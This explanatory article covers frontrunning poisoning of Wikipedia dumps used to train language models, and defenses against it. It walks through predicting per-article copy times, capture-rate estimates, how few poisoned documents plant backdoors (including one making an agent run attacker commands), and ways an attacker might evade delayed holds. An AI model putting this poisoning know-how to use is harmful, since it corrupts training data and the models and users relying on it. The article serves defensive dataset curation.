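# Randomized and delayed snapshots as a defense against frontrunning poisoning of web datasets

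## How a short-lived Wikipedia edit can end up in training data for good

Randomized and delayed snapshots are two defenses against one kind of data poisoning. Data poisoning means placing malicious examples in training data so that a model trained on it misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. A common aim is a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a trigger phrase. Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker can already alter the training set, and studies the resulting damage. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an outsider could get the malicious examples in. For datasets built from Wikipedia, it found that an attacker could do this by making edits at the right time.

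Training datasets that include Wikipedia usually take its text from a snapshot, or dump, which is a copy of the whole encyclopedia published as fixed files. Every user of the dump receives each article as it was when it was copied. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits an article shortly before it is copied. Volunteer editors may undo the edit on the live site a few minutes later, but the dump keeps the bad version. As Carlini put it in *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, the slides of a talk on the work, "Snapshots turn temporary vandalism into a permanent part of the record". A curator can respond by making the time of copying hard to predict, or by giving editors time to review the copied pages before the snapshot becomes final.

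Dataset makers still have good reasons to use dumps. Wikipedia's rules forbid crawling the live site in bulk, and the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs it, publishes dumps for bulk use. BERT's developers told anyone reproducing the training data for their influential early language model to download the latest dump. Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words in BERT's training data, all of the WikiText dataset and 1.5% of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. Its share of newer corpora, which consist mostly of crawled web pages, is far smaller. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) put it at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training corpus.

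### The threat model

Carlini and colleagues assume a relatively unskilled attacker with few resources and no inside knowledge. The attacker can edit Wikipedia, as anyone can, and read public information about the snapshots. They also assume that the curator, who makes and publishes the snapshots (here the Wikimedia Foundation), is honest, gives everyone the same files and does nothing to help the attacker.

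What remains is a delay. Editors need some time to notice a malicious edit and revert it, and this detection time, written Δ, is greater than zero. If the dump process copies article *i* at time t_i, an edit made at any point between t_i − Δ and t_i is still in place when the copy happens. The authors treat this as the attacker's whole opportunity. (Their other attack, split-view poisoning, concerns datasets that list web addresses and has a different remedy.)

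If Δ is short, an attacker who edits at a random time will almost always miss the dump. English Wikipedia had two dumps a month in 2022, so a five-minute edit made at a random moment had roughly one chance in 4,300 of being live when either dump copied the page. The attack therefore depends on how well an outsider can predict t_i, the time when the page is copied.

### Predicting when a dump reaches an article

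The measurements concern the dumps as they ran in 2022, before the newer export system that the Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page now recommends. A dump of English Wikipedia began on the 1st and the 20th of each month. The software sorted all articles by ID number, split the list into chunks and gave each chunk to a separate worker. The workers ran in parallel, each going through its chunk from the lowest ID to the highest. All of this was public, and even the file names included the ID ranges. For example, corpus-wrangler's *Downloading Wikipedia*, a set of notes for users of a text-processing library, cites a file from October 2020 whose name shows that it holds pages 1 to 41,242.

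The dump took nearly a day to produce, so it could copy one article in the morning and another late that night. An edit to the second article could get in hours after it was too late to change the first. An attacker therefore needs to know when each article will be copied, and the dump's start time alone is not enough.

Two regularities supplied it. Wikimedia published live statistics on running dumps, including the start time. And the workers kept nearly the same pace from one dump to the next, so that an article came up at about the same distance from the start each time. Write t_0 for the start of the current dump, t_0,prev for the start of the previous one, and t_i,prev for the moment the previous dump copied article *i*. Then

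t_i ≈ t_0 + (t_i,prev − t_0,prev)

If the last dump started at 02:00 and copied an article at 11:40, and the new one starts at 03:15, the formula gives 12:55.

Wikimedia did not publish t_i,prev, but anyone could work it out afterwards. Wikipedia publicly records the exact time of every edit, and comparing this record with the finished dump shows which edits were included. Wikimedia must have copied an article after the last edit that appears in the dump and before the first edit that is missing. For a single article, this window is often several days long because most articles go a long time between edits.

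Each worker copies the articles in its chunk in order of ID, which narrows the range of times when a given article could have been copied. If the dump includes an edit made at 11:20 to one article, the worker copied every later article in the chunk after 11:20. If the dump lacks an edit made at 11:50 to another article, the worker copied every earlier article before 11:50. Carlini and colleagues used the tightest of these limits to give each article an earliest possible time, t_i^low, and a latest possible time, t_i^high. They then fitted a straight line through each worker's ranges to estimate when each article was copied. The estimates were on average 27 minutes from the farther end of the range, so the average error was at most 27 minutes.

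Using these estimates to predict timings in the next dump added a second error. Most predictions fell within about 30 minutes of the time the same method gave once the new dump was out. Because dumps sped up slightly over time, the workers tended to reach an article a little sooner than predicted.

### How long a bad edit stays up

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates that an attacker could place an edit within an hour, on average, of when the article is actually copied, with about half an hour of error from each source. Whether that is close enough depends on how quickly editors revert the edit.

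To estimate how quickly vandalism on Wikipedia is detected, the researchers used records of all edits to English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022. Vandalizing pages and timing the response would have been more direct, but they considered it unethical. They counted an edit as a revert if its comment contained one of a fixed set of common strings, such as "rv", which they chose by reading samples of comments. They assumed that each revert undid the edit just before it, and took the time between the two as the detection time.

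About 35% of the reverts came more than 30 minutes after the edit, and about 32% came more than an hour after. Most reverts came in the first half hour and few in the second, so an edit that survives the first will probably survive the second too, which helps the attacker.

Carlini and colleagues also conclude from this distribution that editors undo half of such edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, with an average of 2.5 hours. This average looks too low. If 10% of reverts take over a day and another 22% take between an hour and a day, the mean must be at least 0.10 × 24 + 0.22 × 1, or about 2.6 hours, and a few reverts that come weeks late would push it much higher. The percentages are therefore safer to use when designing a defense.

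The method underestimates the revert time when the vandalism is older than the last edit before the revert, because it starts counting from that last edit. The sample also mixes vandalism with good-faith edits that another editor disliked, which may take more or less time to undo. It includes only reverted edits, so malicious changes that nobody noticed are missing from the curve.

### The 6.5% estimate

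An edit misses the dump if the attacker makes it after the worker has copied the article, or so early that editors revert it before then. The attacker therefore wants to edit shortly before the worker copies the article, but does best to aim some way ahead of the predicted time, because a late edit has no chance of being included and an early one has a fair chance of surviving.

The authors expressed this with an adjustment *a*, the same for all articles, so that the attacker edits article *i* at its predicted time t̂_i plus *a*. A negative *a* means editing ahead of the prediction. The share of edits that get into the dump is then at least

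A(a) = (1/|D|) · Σ (1 − p_rev(t̂_i + a; t_i^high)) · (1 − 1[t̂_i + a > t_i^low])

The sum runs over all articles in the set D, and |D| is the number of articles. The first factor is the chance that nobody reverts the edit before the copy, where p_rev comes from the measured revert times. The second is 1 if the edit is in time and 0 if it is late. Both factors use the timing least favorable to the attacker. An edit counts as late if it comes after the *earliest* time the copy could have happened, and it has to survive until the *latest*. Across a range of values tried for *a*, the best result was 0.065.

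This calculation is the source of the claim that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia. The figure is the average probability that a malicious edit ends up in the published snapshot. An attacker who made one edit to each of a thousand articles, chosen without regard to how predictable their snapshot times are, could expect about 65 to get in. The figure is well below the 32% of reverts that take over an hour, mainly because the calculation counts the full width of every bracket against the attacker and assigns zero to any article where the edit falls inside the bracket.

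The calculation leaves out some factors that would lower the figure. According to the paper, Wikipedia's limits on how fast one account can edit, and its bans on vandals' addresses, would probably keep anyone from reaching 6.5% of the encyclopedia. The calculation also uses the best value of *a*, chosen after seeing the results, though an attacker could learn a good value from older dumps. However, it allows only one attempt per article, which could make the figure too low. An attacker who cared about a particular page could restore the text after each revert, and editors would have to catch it every time.

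The study based its estimate entirely on downloaded dumps and edit records and did not test it by editing Wikipedia. Before publication, the authors reported the vulnerability to researchers at Wikimedia, who acknowledged it. The finished dumps confirm the predicted copying times, which is strong evidence that an outsider could predict them in 2022. There is only weak evidence on how editors and anti-vandalism tools would respond to thousands of coordinated edits in one day, because the records contain no such event.

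### Other languages

Carlini and colleagues repeated the analysis on 35 of the 39 non-English languages in Wiki-40B, a dataset often used to train multilingual models. They left out German, Chinese and Czech because they could not get the dumps for the period, and Tagalog because it had too few edits. Estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the 35 Wikipedias were easier to poison than the English one.

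Smaller Wikipedias are more exposed mainly because it is easier to predict when their articles will be copied, not because their editors are slower. A small Wikipedia takes less time to copy, so copying times can vary less, and it changes less between dumps, so the pace is steadier. Some of the larger editions, including Spanish and Italian, had results close to English. The very low results for Slovak and Slovenian are weak evidence of safety. Those editions have few edits from which to estimate copying times, so the brackets are wide, and a wide bracket reduces the lower bound whatever the real risk is.

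The word lists for recognizing reverts are also less reliable outside English, as none of the authors was an active contributor to any Wikipedia. But the stakes are higher there because multilingual datasets rely on Wikipedia more than English ones do. The multilingual version of BERT was trained only on Wikipedia.

### How much poison is enough

When the attack first appeared, researchers measured poison as a percentage of the training set. Poisoning 0.01% of the data had worked in earlier experiments on models that learn from captioned images, and Carlini and colleagues used that figure as their yardstick. By that measure, poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia looked like more than enough. The comparison is less clear for a model trained on a large web corpus, because 6.5% of the Wikipedia documents in Dolma 3 would be about 0.004% of all the documents in the corpus.

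Later work suggests that the percentage is the wrong measure. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each size was trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a standard ratio, and the two smaller sizes were also trained on half and double that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They trained three models for every combination, 72 in total.

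The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a text is, and counted the backdoor as working if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, with a rise of more than 200 by the end of training. The largest model had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text made no visible difference. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens, about a sixtieth of the old threshold.

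Combining this with the capture probability gives a rough estimate of how many edits the attack needs. At a capture probability of 6.5%, getting 250 poisoned articles into a dump takes about 3,850 edits, all within the day or so of one dump. At 25.3%, the highest figure for any language, it takes about 1,000. Rate limits and bans would hinder an attacker at that volume, but these numbers are small compared with the millions of articles that a percentage threshold seemed to require.

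The figure of 250 poisoned documents may not hold for other attacks or training setups. Souly and colleagues tested a narrow set of behaviors and did not establish whether backdoors planted this way survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Their smaller tests suggest that they may not. In a 6.9-billion-parameter model with a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, fine-tuning on 2,000 examples of answering in English removed the effect almost entirely. They also put the poison straight into the training data, whereas most corpora are filtered first. Graf and colleagues found that automated rewriting of documents, a step some developers now use, destroyed gibberish poison but left about two-thirds of planted false claims intact. Later training weakened the effect of such claims in their models. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with 0.1%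 poison, instruction tuning reduced a 19-point shift toward the attacker's preferred brand to under 3 points.

More harmful behavior seems to need more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes a model acting as a command-line agent run an attacker's command. The backdoor survived later training on clean data in models of up to 4 billion parameters. With poison at 0.1% of the corpus, one 4-billion-parameter model ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 20% of the prompts that contained a rare trigger string. With poison at 0.0005%, the figure was 1.4% in a single training run. That smaller dose was still 2,500 documents, ten times the number that was enough to make a model produce gibberish.

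## Randomizing when each page is copied

A frontrunning attacker has to know roughly when a snapshot will copy a page. The curator can keep the attacker from knowing this by starting the run at a random time, copying the pages in a random order, or spreading the copying over a longer window.

A random start time is the easiest of these to set up, but it does little by itself. If the pages are copied in a fixed order and the start time becomes public during the run, as it did in 2022, an attacker can use the previous run to predict when the remaining pages will be copied, and has hours to prepare for most articles. Hiding the start time until the run ends would help more, but every page's copy time would still depend on that one unknown. An attacker who guessed it correctly could get most of a large batch of edits into one dump, and after a wrong guess could try again at the next.

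A random order removes this dependence, because knowing when one page was copied doesn't help an attacker predict when the next will be. Carlini and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia copy pages in random order instead of by article ID, and lengthen the run where necessary. To be certain of success, an attacker would then have to keep the malicious text in place for the entire run.

The order must stay secret until the last page has been copied. If the curator generates it from something guessable, such as the date, an attacker can work out each page's place in the queue. Uploading each file as soon as it is ready can also reveal the order. When one hour of the run remains, any page that has not yet appeared must be copied within that hour, so an attacker who edits it then faces a window of one hour instead of a day. The curator should draw a new order for every run from a secure random number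 generator and publish nothing until the run ends. The curator can then safely reveal the order.

### The 1 − Δ/L formula

Suppose a run starts at t_0 and copies each page at a moment drawn uniformly from the next L hours. The attacker edits a page at t_0 and editors revert the edit Δ hours later. The edit gets into the snapshot only if the copy happens during those Δ hours, so for Δ < L

capture probability = Δ/L

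protected share = 1 − Δ/L

Assuming an average detection time of 2.5 hours and a 24-hour run, Carlini and colleagues conclude that copying articles in random order would protect 89.5% of them. (1 − 2.5/24 is 89.6%.) The English dump already took nearly a day in 2022, so Wikimedia could have had this protection just by shuffling the order in which it copied articles.

If L is shorter than Δ, the edit outlasts the run and is always included in the snapshot. Shuffling the page order therefore achieves little for a small Wikipedia whose dump finishes within an hour, unless the curator also slows the dump down. Similarly, a 24-hour window has no effect on a neglected article where vandalism usually lasts two days. The paper warns that attackers might choose less active articles or languages with fewer moderators.

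### Testing the formula against measured revert times

A single value of Δ hides a very wide spread. By the paper's own measurements, editors undo half of bad edits within five minutes, but 10% are still up after a day. Let S(u) be the share of edits still in place *u* hours after the attacker makes them. If the attacker edits at the start of the run, a copy made *u* hours later captures the edit with probability S(u). Every copying time is equally likely, so the capture probability is the average of S over the window:

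capture probability = (1/L) ∫₀ᴸ S(u) du

Since S can only fall, a single edit is most likely to enter the snapshot if the attacker makes it when copying starts. An earlier edit gives editors more time to find it, and a later one misses the pages already copied.

The paper gives S, the share of edits still in place, at only four points, but these are enough to limit how long an average edit could be live during a 24-hour run. Within each interval, S lies between its values at the two ends. Multiplying the lower value by the length of each interval and adding the results gives the minimum time, and doing the same with the higher value gives the maximum.

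| Time since the edit | Share still in place, start to end of interval | Least time live (hours) | Most time live (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 minutes | 100% to 50% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 50% to 35% | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 30 minutes to 1 hour | 35% to 32% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 1 to 24 hours | 32% to 10% | 2.30 | 7.36 |
| Total | | 2.65 | 7.83 |

Dividing the totals by 24 gives a capture probability between 11% and 33%. If we guess that the share falls steadily with the logarithm of time between one hour and one day, the probability is about 17%, and random order would protect about 83% of pages from one edit each. The paper's figure of 89.5% is just above the implied protection range of 67% to 89% because the paper uses the 2.5-hour average, which is too low.

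Nearly all the remaining risk comes from edits that survive the first hour. Catching more of these edits within the day would therefore reduce the risk far more than removing obvious vandalism faster.

### How much harder the attack becomes

The figure of 11% to 33% for random order does not show that shuffling helps the attacker, because it is not directly comparable to the 6.5% that Carlini and colleagues estimated for the 2022 dumps. The 6.5% is a cautious minimum, lowered to allow for the researchers' uncertainty about when pages were copied. The calculation for random order includes no such reduction.

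A fairer comparison is with a well-timed edit under a fixed order. An edit made 5 to 30 minutes before the page is copied has a 35% to 50% chance of still being there. The next table applies the same method to several windows and converts the results into the average number of edits needed to get 250 poisoned documents into the snapshot, which was enough to plant a simple backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues.

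| How the curator copies the pages | Capture probability of one edit | Edits needed for 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, edit 5 to 30 minutes ahead | 35% to 50% | 500 to 710 |
| Random order over 1 hour | 35% to 47% | 540 to 720 |
| Random order over 24 hours | 11% to 33% | 770 to 2,270 |
| Random order over 7 days | 1.6% to 13% | 1,900 to 15,900 |

At the 17% estimate, a 24-hour shuffle makes the attacker do two to three times as much work. That is worthwhile for a change that takes so little effort, but it is much less than the tenfold reduction readers might infer from "89.5% protected". For a week-long shuffle, the range is very wide because the paper does not report how long the longest-lasting 10% of edits stay up.

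All these figures assume one edit per page. Carlini and colleagues say their protection would be weaker against an attacker who uses Sybil accounts (many accounts controlled by one person) to restore the bad text automatically after each revert. The chance that the snapshot includes the text then depends on the share of the window during which it is on the page. If the attacker checks a page every hour and restores the text whenever it is gone, and editors react no faster than they did the first time, the text is live for at least 35% of the day. This nearly cancels the benefit of shuffling for that page.

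That assumption favors the attacker, because a page vandalized ten times in a day attracts attention, and administrators can lock it or block the accounts. Repetition also takes up to 24 edits for one page. An attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents from any articles would do better to edit more pages once each, at the start of the run. Repeated editing is mainly a danger to particular articles, such as the page about a company or a politician.

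### When Wikimedia's exports fix the text

Shuffling works only if it changes when the software chooses which revision, or saved version, of a page goes into the snapshot. The software can make this choice well before it writes the text to a file.

Wikimedia's older dumps are made in two passes. MediaWiki, the software that runs Wikipedia, has a dump script that can leave out the page text, and a separate script fills the text in afterwards. The first pass therefore fixes which revisions the dump will contain. The second pass can finish much later. Wikimedia's log *mowiki dump progress on 20171201* (2017), for the small Moldovan Wikipedia, shows that the first pass finished on the afternoon of December 1 and the articles file on the evening of December 2, more than 31 hours later. Randomizing the order of the second pass would not have protected the dump, because the revisions had already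 been chosen. A curator using such a system should randomize the order of the first pass, and make it take longer if it is short. The published files can still be in ID order.

The newer system separates the two steps further. In January 2026, Wikimedia decided to publish its new exports alongside the older dumps and to produce both once a month, ending the mid-month run. It also deprecated the older files of current pages and full page histories. *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a task on Wikimedia's public tracker, Phabricator, records the decision. An engineer added that there was no plan to remove the older pages-articles files, which hold the articles without the discussion pages, so a dataset builder may be using either system.

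The new exports come from two stored tables. The first holds all revisions. In the design described in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Reconciliation mechanism to detect and fetch missing/mismatched revisions*, edits reach this table after about an hour, and a daily job compares its recent entries with a copy of the live database. The second table holds only the current revision of each page and is updated once a day, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*. On the 1st of the month, the jobs in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps* turn both tables into files. In a test, the full history of English Wikipedia took about 26 hours to export.

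Those 26 hours are probably useless as a random window. The export program takes a cut-off date as a setting. In a January 2024 test on Simple English Wikipedia, recorded in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement an Airflow job that runs and publishes the XML dumps*, an engineer set the cut-off to December 1, about seven weeks before the program ran. The production exports may use a different setting, but with any shared cut-off, the order in which the program writes the pages doesn't affect which revisions they contain.

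A cut-off known in advance would also spare the attacker the hardest part of the 2022 attack, estimating when each article would be copied, because a single deadline would apply to all of them. But the attacker would have to make every edit shortly before that deadline, so Wikipedia's limits on editing speed would be a bigger obstacle than when the best times to edit were spread over a day. Wikimedia could restore the protection of random order by giving each page its own secret cut-off, since the history table already contains the earlier revisions.

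### Choosing a random past revision

Anyone who builds a dataset from Wikipedia can do the same without Wikimedia's help. The builder downloads the full revision history and picks a window that has already closed, such as the last 14 days before the export's cut-off, then draws a random moment in that window for each article and takes the revision that was live at that moment. Because the moments are drawn after the window closes, there is nothing to keep secret while it is open, and even an attacker who knows the method and the dates cannot tell which moment will count for any article.

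The chance of capturing a malicious edit is the share of the window during which the edit is live. Over 14 days, that chance is 0.025% for an edit that lasts five minutes, 0.74% for one that lasts 2.5 hours, and 50% for one that lasts a week. Averaged over the revert times that Carlini and colleagues measured, an edit made at the start of the window has between a 0.8% and a 12% chance of being captured, so an attacker would need between about 2,150 and 31,700 edits to get 250 poisoned documents into the dataset. The 12% figure applies if every edit that survives the first day also survives the full two weeks. Randomizing the copy time doesn't help against an edit that stays up for the whole window.

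A builder can narrow this range by measuring current revert times. A query on Wikimedia Phabricator uses a field in Wikimedia's edit history that records how many seconds passed before another edit restored an earlier version of the page. Using this field should be more reliable than searching edit comments, but it still misses bad edits that nobody reverted.

Only articles edited during the window need a draw, because the others had the same text throughout. The builder can take those from an ordinary snapshot made at the end of the window and replace only the articles that changed. Wikimedia's *Analytics Datasets* includes edit records for English Wikipedia in monthly files, which would help in finding them. Some cases need a rule:

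- An article created during the window may not have existed at the chosen moment. The builder should leave it out, since using its first revision would let an attacker poison the dataset by creating pages.
- Administrators sometimes hide the text of a revision, and the public files then omit it. The builder can draw another moment for that article.

Randomizing the snapshots makes the dataset less current. With a 14-day window, snapshots are taken on average seven days before the window ends, which adds to the wait for a monthly export. This matters little for most articles but more for those about current events. The dataset can also miss good edits. If editors correct a long-standing error halfway through the window, there is a 50% chance that the dataset contains the uncorrected version, whereas a snapshot taken at the end would include the correction. And because the snapshots are from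 different moments, two related pages may be inconsistent. A longer window makes all three problems worse and adds little protection once the only bad edits left are those that last for weeks.

### Wikimedia's response

Carlini and colleagues sent Wikimedia an account of the attack and their proposed defenses. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the problem, but the paper reports no change to the dumps in response.

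The engineers who built the export jobs for the later redesign wanted simpler code and greater reliability, and the January 2026 decision describes the new files as more stable. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* adds formal service guarantees and the retirement of the older XML export to these goals. None of these records mentions poisoning or indicates that Wikimedia has adopted random timing or a review period. Ending the mid-month run halved the number of dumps an attacker can target each year, but the remaining monthly run still has a fixed date.

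## Holding a snapshot until edits have been reviewed

A curator can also leave the copying times predictable and delay publication until editors have had time to find the bad edits. Carlini and colleagues consider this more comprehensive than random order. The procedure has four steps:

1. Copy the page at time t_i, as now.
2. Hold the copy for a period T that is longer than the detection time Δ.
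3. Apply to the copy any corrections that trusted editors made to the live page during the hold, and ignore all other edits.
4. Publish the result at t_i + T.

The table follows one article through a 24-hour hold.

| Time | What happens on the live page | What the curator does |
|---|---|---|
| June 1, 11:50 | A new account adds a false claim | Nothing |
| June 1, 12:00 | The false claim is still there | Copies the page, including the claim |
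| June 1, 14:10 | A trusted editor reverts the claim | Applies the revert to the copy |
| June 1, 18:00 | An unregistered reader adds a correct date | Leaves it for the next snapshot |
| June 2, 11:58 | The attacker's second account deletes a paragraph | Ignores the deletion |
| June 2, 12:00 | The hold ends | Publishes the page as it was before 11:50 on June 1 |

Copying the page a day later would only give the attacker a later deadline. The attacker would edit at 11:58 on June 2, and the new text would enter the snapshot after two minutes on the site. The same problem would arise if the curator accepted everyone's edits during the hold, because an attacker could delete a passage or reverse a correction just before publication.

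The curator therefore needs a list of trusted editors. The curator could base it on Wikimedia Phabricator's *Baseline* (2023), a study plan that singles out users with the right to roll back, review or patrol edits, block accounts or delete pages. The list should also include anti-vandalism bots, which often revert an edit within seconds.

Reverts are the easiest corrections to apply, since the curator can publish the earlier version that the editor restored. If a trusted editor rewrites a sentence instead, the version they save also contains anything strangers have added since the snapshot, so the curator has to transfer only the trusted editor's change.

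An attacker can evade this procedure by inserting text a minute before the copy and removing it a minute after. Trusted editors then find nothing to correct on the live page, and the curator ignores the removal because it came from an untrusted account. Such a removal would not stand out. In *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?*, Zhou, Chen and Budak (2026) counted 12,666 article edits by newcomers that were reverted within 48 hours. The newcomers had reverted 1,375 of these themselves, half of them within a minute. To prevent this attack, the curator can check whether newly added text disappeared during the hold without a trusted editor removing it. If so, the curator publishes the article's text from the previous snapshot, which has already been through a hold. An attacker could abuse this rule to keep an article out of date, but not to add text to it.

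### What a one-day hold achieves

Carlini and colleagues measured how long editors take to revert bad edits. By their figures, lengthening the wait from five minutes to one day raises the share reverted from 50% to 90%, cutting the share that survives to a fifth. The next table shows, from the same data, how many edits an attacker would need to get 250 poisoned documents into the snapshot if the attacker makes every edit just before the copy.

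| Hold period | Capture probability of one edit | Edits needed for 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 50% | 500 |
| 30 minutes | 35% | 710 |
| 1 hour | 32% | 780 |
| 1 day | 10% | 2,500 |

Random order over 24 hours required between 770 and 2,270 edits, so a one-day hold is at least somewhat better and perhaps about three times better. It also works against an attacker who knows the copying time to the second. Repeated editing nearly cancels the benefit of random order for a single page, but it helps the attacker much less against a hold, because text restored after the copy is made doesn't enter the snapshot, and one revert by a trusted editor during the hold removes the attacker's text from it.

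The 10% figure is probably too low for two reasons. The sample leaves out edits that nobody caught, and Carlini and colleagues counted reverts by anyone, whereas the procedure applies only reverts by trusted editors.

### Choosing the hold period

A curator deciding whether to wait longer than a day needs to know how many bad edits last that long. The largest recent count comes from xcollazo (2026), a Wikimedia engineer who was working out how far back a daily data job should look for reverts. It covers 467 million revisions across all of Wikimedia's wikis, each undone by a later edit that exactly restored an earlier version. Editors and bots undid 55% of them within 48 hours, 62% within 7 days, 70% within 30 days and 87% within a year.

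In this count, waiting catches about 1.3% of the total per extra day between day 2 and day 7, and about 0.4% per extra day between day 7 and day 30.

These percentages do not measure how fast editors remove vandalism. The count goes back to 2001 and includes ordinary disputes and changes that one bot made and another reversed. It also includes Wikimedia's other projects, such as the Wiktionary dictionaries, which make up all 30 wikis on the engineer's list of those where reverts most often came in a later calendar month. On the Chinese Wiktionary, 96% of nearly 700,000 reverted revisions were undone in a later calendar month, which suggests bulk maintenance more than vandalism. Like the earlier sample, the count omits bad edits that nobody undid.

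Studies limited to vandalism have found much shorter times, but they are old or small. *Study of vandalism survival times* (Cobb, 2009), published in the community newspaper The Signpost, found a median survival time of four minutes on English Wikipedia. It took the most recent clear case of vandalism from the histories of 100 random articles. A few cases lasted so long that Cobb considered the mean meaningless, which is another reason not to base T on an average.

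Zhou and colleagues' study of newcomers between 2021 and 2026 is a better guide to how quickly people revert edits that don't look like vandalism. All the newcomers had asked a volunteer mentor a question, so most were probably trying to help. About 77% of all their reverted edits were undone within 48 hours. Among those that other people undid in that time, the median time to reversion was 105 minutes. An attacker who writes plausible text should expect times closer to these than to Cobb's four minutes.

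Both studies cover only English Wikipedia. For any other language, the curator should measure revert times from that wiki's own edit history. The curator can start from the working definition of vandalism in Wikimedia Phabricator's *What is the efficiency of Automoderator in countering vandalism on wikis?*, a plan for evaluating an automatic reverting tool. Under that definition, an article edit is vandalism if it was made by an account with fewer than 15 edits and less than 48 hours of activity, and a different editor reverted it within 12 hours. The curator should drop the 12-hour limit, because it excludes the edits that took longer to revert, which are the ones that matter when choosing T.

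### Filtering by later reverts

A dataset builder can apply a hold without Wikimedia's help by downloading a dump and waiting for the edit history that covers the following weeks. Wikimedia publishes this history around the end of the first week of each month, with reverted revisions marked. A builder who takes the October 1 dump can check it against October's edits in early November. This gives a hold of about 30 days, and the dataset is about five weeks old when it is finished.

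For each article, the builder checks whether anyone reverted the dump's revision during the hold. If nobody did, the builder keeps it. Otherwise, the builder uses the full revision history to replace it with the newest earlier revision that nobody reverted.

This rule accepts reverts from anyone, so it also catches an attacker who restores the page right after the builder copies it. Accepting them is less dangerous here because a revert can only make the builder choose an older version. An attacker could still use a revert to bring back an error that an editor had recently fixed by hand. Checking who made the revert would reduce that risk.

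The marks in the history files need some care:

- **Partial reverts.** An editor can use Wikipedia's undo function to remove one bad edit and keep the good ones that followed. The result matches no earlier version, so a search for exact restorations misses it. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Explore activity at different levels of patrolling on Wikipedia* recommends also checking the tags that the software adds to undo and rollback edits. The tag on a reverted edit does not show when or by whom it was reverted, but Zhou and colleagues found the reverting edit in the page history for 98.6% of tagged edits.
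- **False reverts.** The software compares hashes, short fingerprints of each revision's text, and can mistake two missing hashes for identical text. An analyst writing in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Evaluate Time to Revert data in the datalake* found a page where this had marked three months of edits as reverted. The same fault may explain why xcollazo's data, which run to the end of March 2026, show over a million late reverts on English Wikipedia on April 1, three times as many as on any other day. A builder should ignore matches between missing hashes.
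- **Changing records.** A revert today can change the entry for an edit made years ago, so the builder should download the whole history each time. Wikimedia keeps only the last two versions online, and anyone who wants to reproduce the dataset later needs a private copy.

Some edits disappear without a revert because another editor rewrites the paragraph. To account for this, *HelloFresh* (2024), a project that tests language models on recent Wikipedia edits, accepts an edit only if the paragraph stays unchanged through at least 2 + L/10 further edits to the article, where L is the number of paragraphs. For an article with 40 paragraphs, that means six more edits. Counting edits instead of days suits quiet articles, where a month can pass without anyone looking at the page. But an attacker could make the extra edits from other accounts, so a builder who uses this rule to protect a snapshot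 should count only edits by trusted editors.

Filtering of this kind is practical for a whole encyclopedia. *WPTokens* (2026), a dataset for studying how French Wikipedia regulates itself, leaves out both reverted and reverting revisions when it traces changes to the text. These make up 9.0% of the 153.6 million revisions. About 790,000 of them were reverts that someone else then reverted. A program can't easily determine which side of such a dispute was right, so the safest choice for a training set is the version from before it began.

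Holding a snapshot keeps some good edits out of the dataset. Experienced editors often revert newcomers who meant well, and restoring an old version also removes any useful changes made since. A correction that arrives during the hold has to wait for the next dataset unless a trusted editor made it. For articles about current events, a 30-day hold may do more harm than good, and a builder could use a shorter one.

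### Earlier systems that chose reviewed revisions

Several Wikipedias already record which revisions a trusted editor has approved. They use Flagged Revisions, an extension that shows readers the latest approved version of a page instead of the newest one. Edits by trusted users go live at once, while edits by new or unregistered users wait in a queue. In *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022) compared 17 language editions in the year before and the year after each edition turned the system on.

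The number of bad edits that readers could see, measured as visible edits that someone later reverted, fell sharply, by 1.27 standard deviations of each wiki's monthly figures overall and by about 1.8 for unregistered users. Some drop was inevitable because the system hides unregistered users' edits until someone reviews them, but the size of the drop indicates that reviewers seldom approved edits that others later reverted. Tran and colleagues found some evidence that the system discouraged people without accounts, and otherwise only moderate effects on the amount and quality of editing.

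Wikimedia publishes the list of approved revisions for these wikis, so a builder can take the latest approved version of each article without waiting. However, German Wikipedia automatically trusts an account after 300 edits, at least 30 of them with comments, and a patient attacker could meet that threshold. Reviewers also fall behind. In 2025, Wikimedia Phabricator's *[WE1.5.3] Wikipedia Patrolling Measurement* reported a noticeable share of unreviewed edits on German and Polish Wikipedia that a model rated as likely to need reverting.

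This option is not available for most of English Wikipedia. According to *Challenges in Restructuring Community-based Moderation* (2024), English Wikipedia's editors agreed to use a version of Flagged Revisions only for rarely edited articles with a lot of vandalism. Some objected that this protects a page only after people have vandalized it repeatedly. In 2017, Wikimedia stopped adding Flagged Revisions to further wikis because of technical problems and the staff time it required.

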